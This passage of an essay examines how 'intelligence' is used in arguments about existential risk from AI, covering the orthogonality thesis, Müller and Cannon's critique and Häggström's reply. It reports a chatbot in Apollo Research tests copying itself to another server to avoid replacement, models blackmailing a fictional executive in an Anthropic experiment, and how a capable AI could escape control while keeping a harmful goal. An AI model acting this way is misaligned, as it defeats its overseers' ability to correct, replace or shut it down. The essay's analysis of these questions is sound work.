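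Hinton also moves from derived to basic self-preservation. In a 2025 lecture, he described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned it would be replaced, and concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine traced the story to tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies AI safety. The testers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy and achieve that goal at all costs, and said that nothing else mattered. Copying itself was a sensible way to follow those instructions. The test supports Russell's argument fairly well, but it doesn't show that the chatbot valued survival for its own sake, as people do.

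### Two senses of intelligence in one argument

The philosophers Vincent Müller (not the biologist Viktor Müller) and Michael Cannon think that the standard case for *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, fails because its word "intelligence" changes meaning. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set the argument out like this:

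1. AI may well become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The second premise is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but they think each is true only in its own sense of "intelligence". The first premise uses *general* intelligence, which is human-like but greater ability in virtually every domain, while the second uses *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. Neither sense requires benefit to the agent, so adding or removing a benefit condition would not repair the argument.

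If both premises use the general sense of intelligence, the machine may be able to question its goals. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and they sometimes change them. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that was better than people at nearly everything would be worse at this. If the machine decided that making paperclips was not worth a human life, it would not be much of a threat.

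Using the instrumental sense throughout creates a different problem. A program that only searches for good moves in the board game Go has no information about off switches or bank robberies. To become dangerous, it has to consider things outside the game and think, "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can do that would never think, "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

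In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that a machine that cares only about winning at Go could consider the thought that something else is more important, and reject it. He points out that intelligence involves rejecting false ideas as well as finding true ones. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it won't conclude that it is. For the Go machine, "more important" means "leads to more wins", so the thought that something else is more important than winning is false.

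Häggström explains in the same way why such a machine would keep its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Changing would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. If a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser took up ecosystem preservation, and promised a mountain of paperclips if it did, the maximiser would agree to change.

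This is a good reply about a machine with one fixed goal that it knows perfectly. Häggström's thought experiment assumes that training produces such machines, but whether it does is a factual question. He admits that his reply could fail if there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. He doubts that all three are true. Even if they are, humans might not survive, because the moral truth might be that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, and human brains are not the most efficient way to produce it.

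Chalmers's test cannot settle this last disagreement. People who believe in objective moral truths will say that Häggström changes the subject when he replaces "more important" with "leads to more wins". Chalmers allows an exception for very basic words such as "good", because banning them may leave people unable to state a real disagreement.

But the argument for risk can be made without both senses of "intelligence". A machine that was much better than people at planning, persuading and breaking into computers could escape their control, however it reasoned about ethics. If it also had a harmful goal and kept it, people would be in serious danger. Müller and Cannon concede much of this, accepting that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant and perhaps catastrophic damage.

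The orthogonality thesis does not establish how likely the harmful goal is. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, separates two versions of the thesis. The strong version is that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, and the weak version is that almost any such combination is possible in some environment. The argument does not need the strong version, but the weak version is not enough, because the environment in question might be nothing like ours. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the claim that hostile AI is possible and then treating it as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The argument also needs evidence about the goals that real training produces.

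*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* offers some reasons for optimism about those goals. No system can examine every possible plan. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has more than 10^88 sequences. A capable system therefore has to judge quickly what is relevant, and language models learn to do this from human writing, which is full of human values. The paper argues that a model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because the idea is so remote from anything sensible in its training. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would lack this guidance and have too many possibilities to search.

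The paper is right that a capable system needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but this doesn't have to involve ethics. Chess programs beat every human player by concentrating on moves that tend to win. Human writing also contains plenty of bad behaviour, and models trained on it blackmailed a fictional executive in Anthropic's experiment.

### One word or two?

Writers could avoid some of these confusions by always including benefit to the agent in the definition of intelligence, by never including it, or by using separate terms for ability and for having something at stake, but each option has drawbacks.

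| Remedy | Cost to biology | Cost to AI measurement | Cost to public debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always include benefit | Biologists have to decide who benefits before they can call an act intelligent, as with the bee | Models that gain nothing score nothing, however much they improve | "AI is not intelligent" sounds like "AI is not dangerous" |
| Never include benefit | Biologists have to explain separately how an ability helps the animal | Almost none, since most tests already work this way | "More intelligent than us" sounds like a rival with ambitions |
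| Use two terms | Biologists have to report two findings instead of one | Testers need a second measure, and nobody has a good one for machines | People have to learn a distinction that everyday speech ignores |

Always including benefit in the definition of intelligence is the remedy with the greatest drawbacks for anyone concerned about risk. A laboratory that used Lee's definition would have recorded no increase in intelligence between a program that could barely add and one that settled VP ≠ VNP. It would still need a second term for what had increased.

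Chalmers notes that disputes about words can have serious consequences in law and politics, as when people argue about what counts as torture. Disputes about "intelligence" could too. Lee wants AI regulated, but if a legislature wrote benefit to the agent into its legal definition of AI, a company could argue that none of its products was AI and that the law did not apply to them.

A definition of intelligence that leaves out benefit to the agent works well for measurement, and biologists can accept it, as the researchers at the 2025 workshop on animal intelligence did. But people read more into the word than the definition contains. Harari's audience knows that intelligent people usually want things for themselves and may assume the same of intelligent machines, so a speaker who calls a machine intelligent should say whether it wants anything.

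That is a reason to prefer two terms, though they don't have to be new. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls systems that serve goals from outside "allotelic" and describes the human ability to choose one's own goals as "autotely", but neither word is likely to catch on outside universities. It is easier to keep "intelligence" for ability, which is what most tests already measure, and to ask in ordinary words whether anything is at stake for the system. This would also let biologists study whether having a stake makes animals better at solving problems, because the definition would not assume the answer.

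Separate terms for ability and for having something at stake are still not enough to assess risk. An agent with great ability and nothing at stake could still spend months pursuing a badly chosen goal. A regulator would also have to ask whether the agent keeps its goals from one task to the next and what it can do without anyone's approval.
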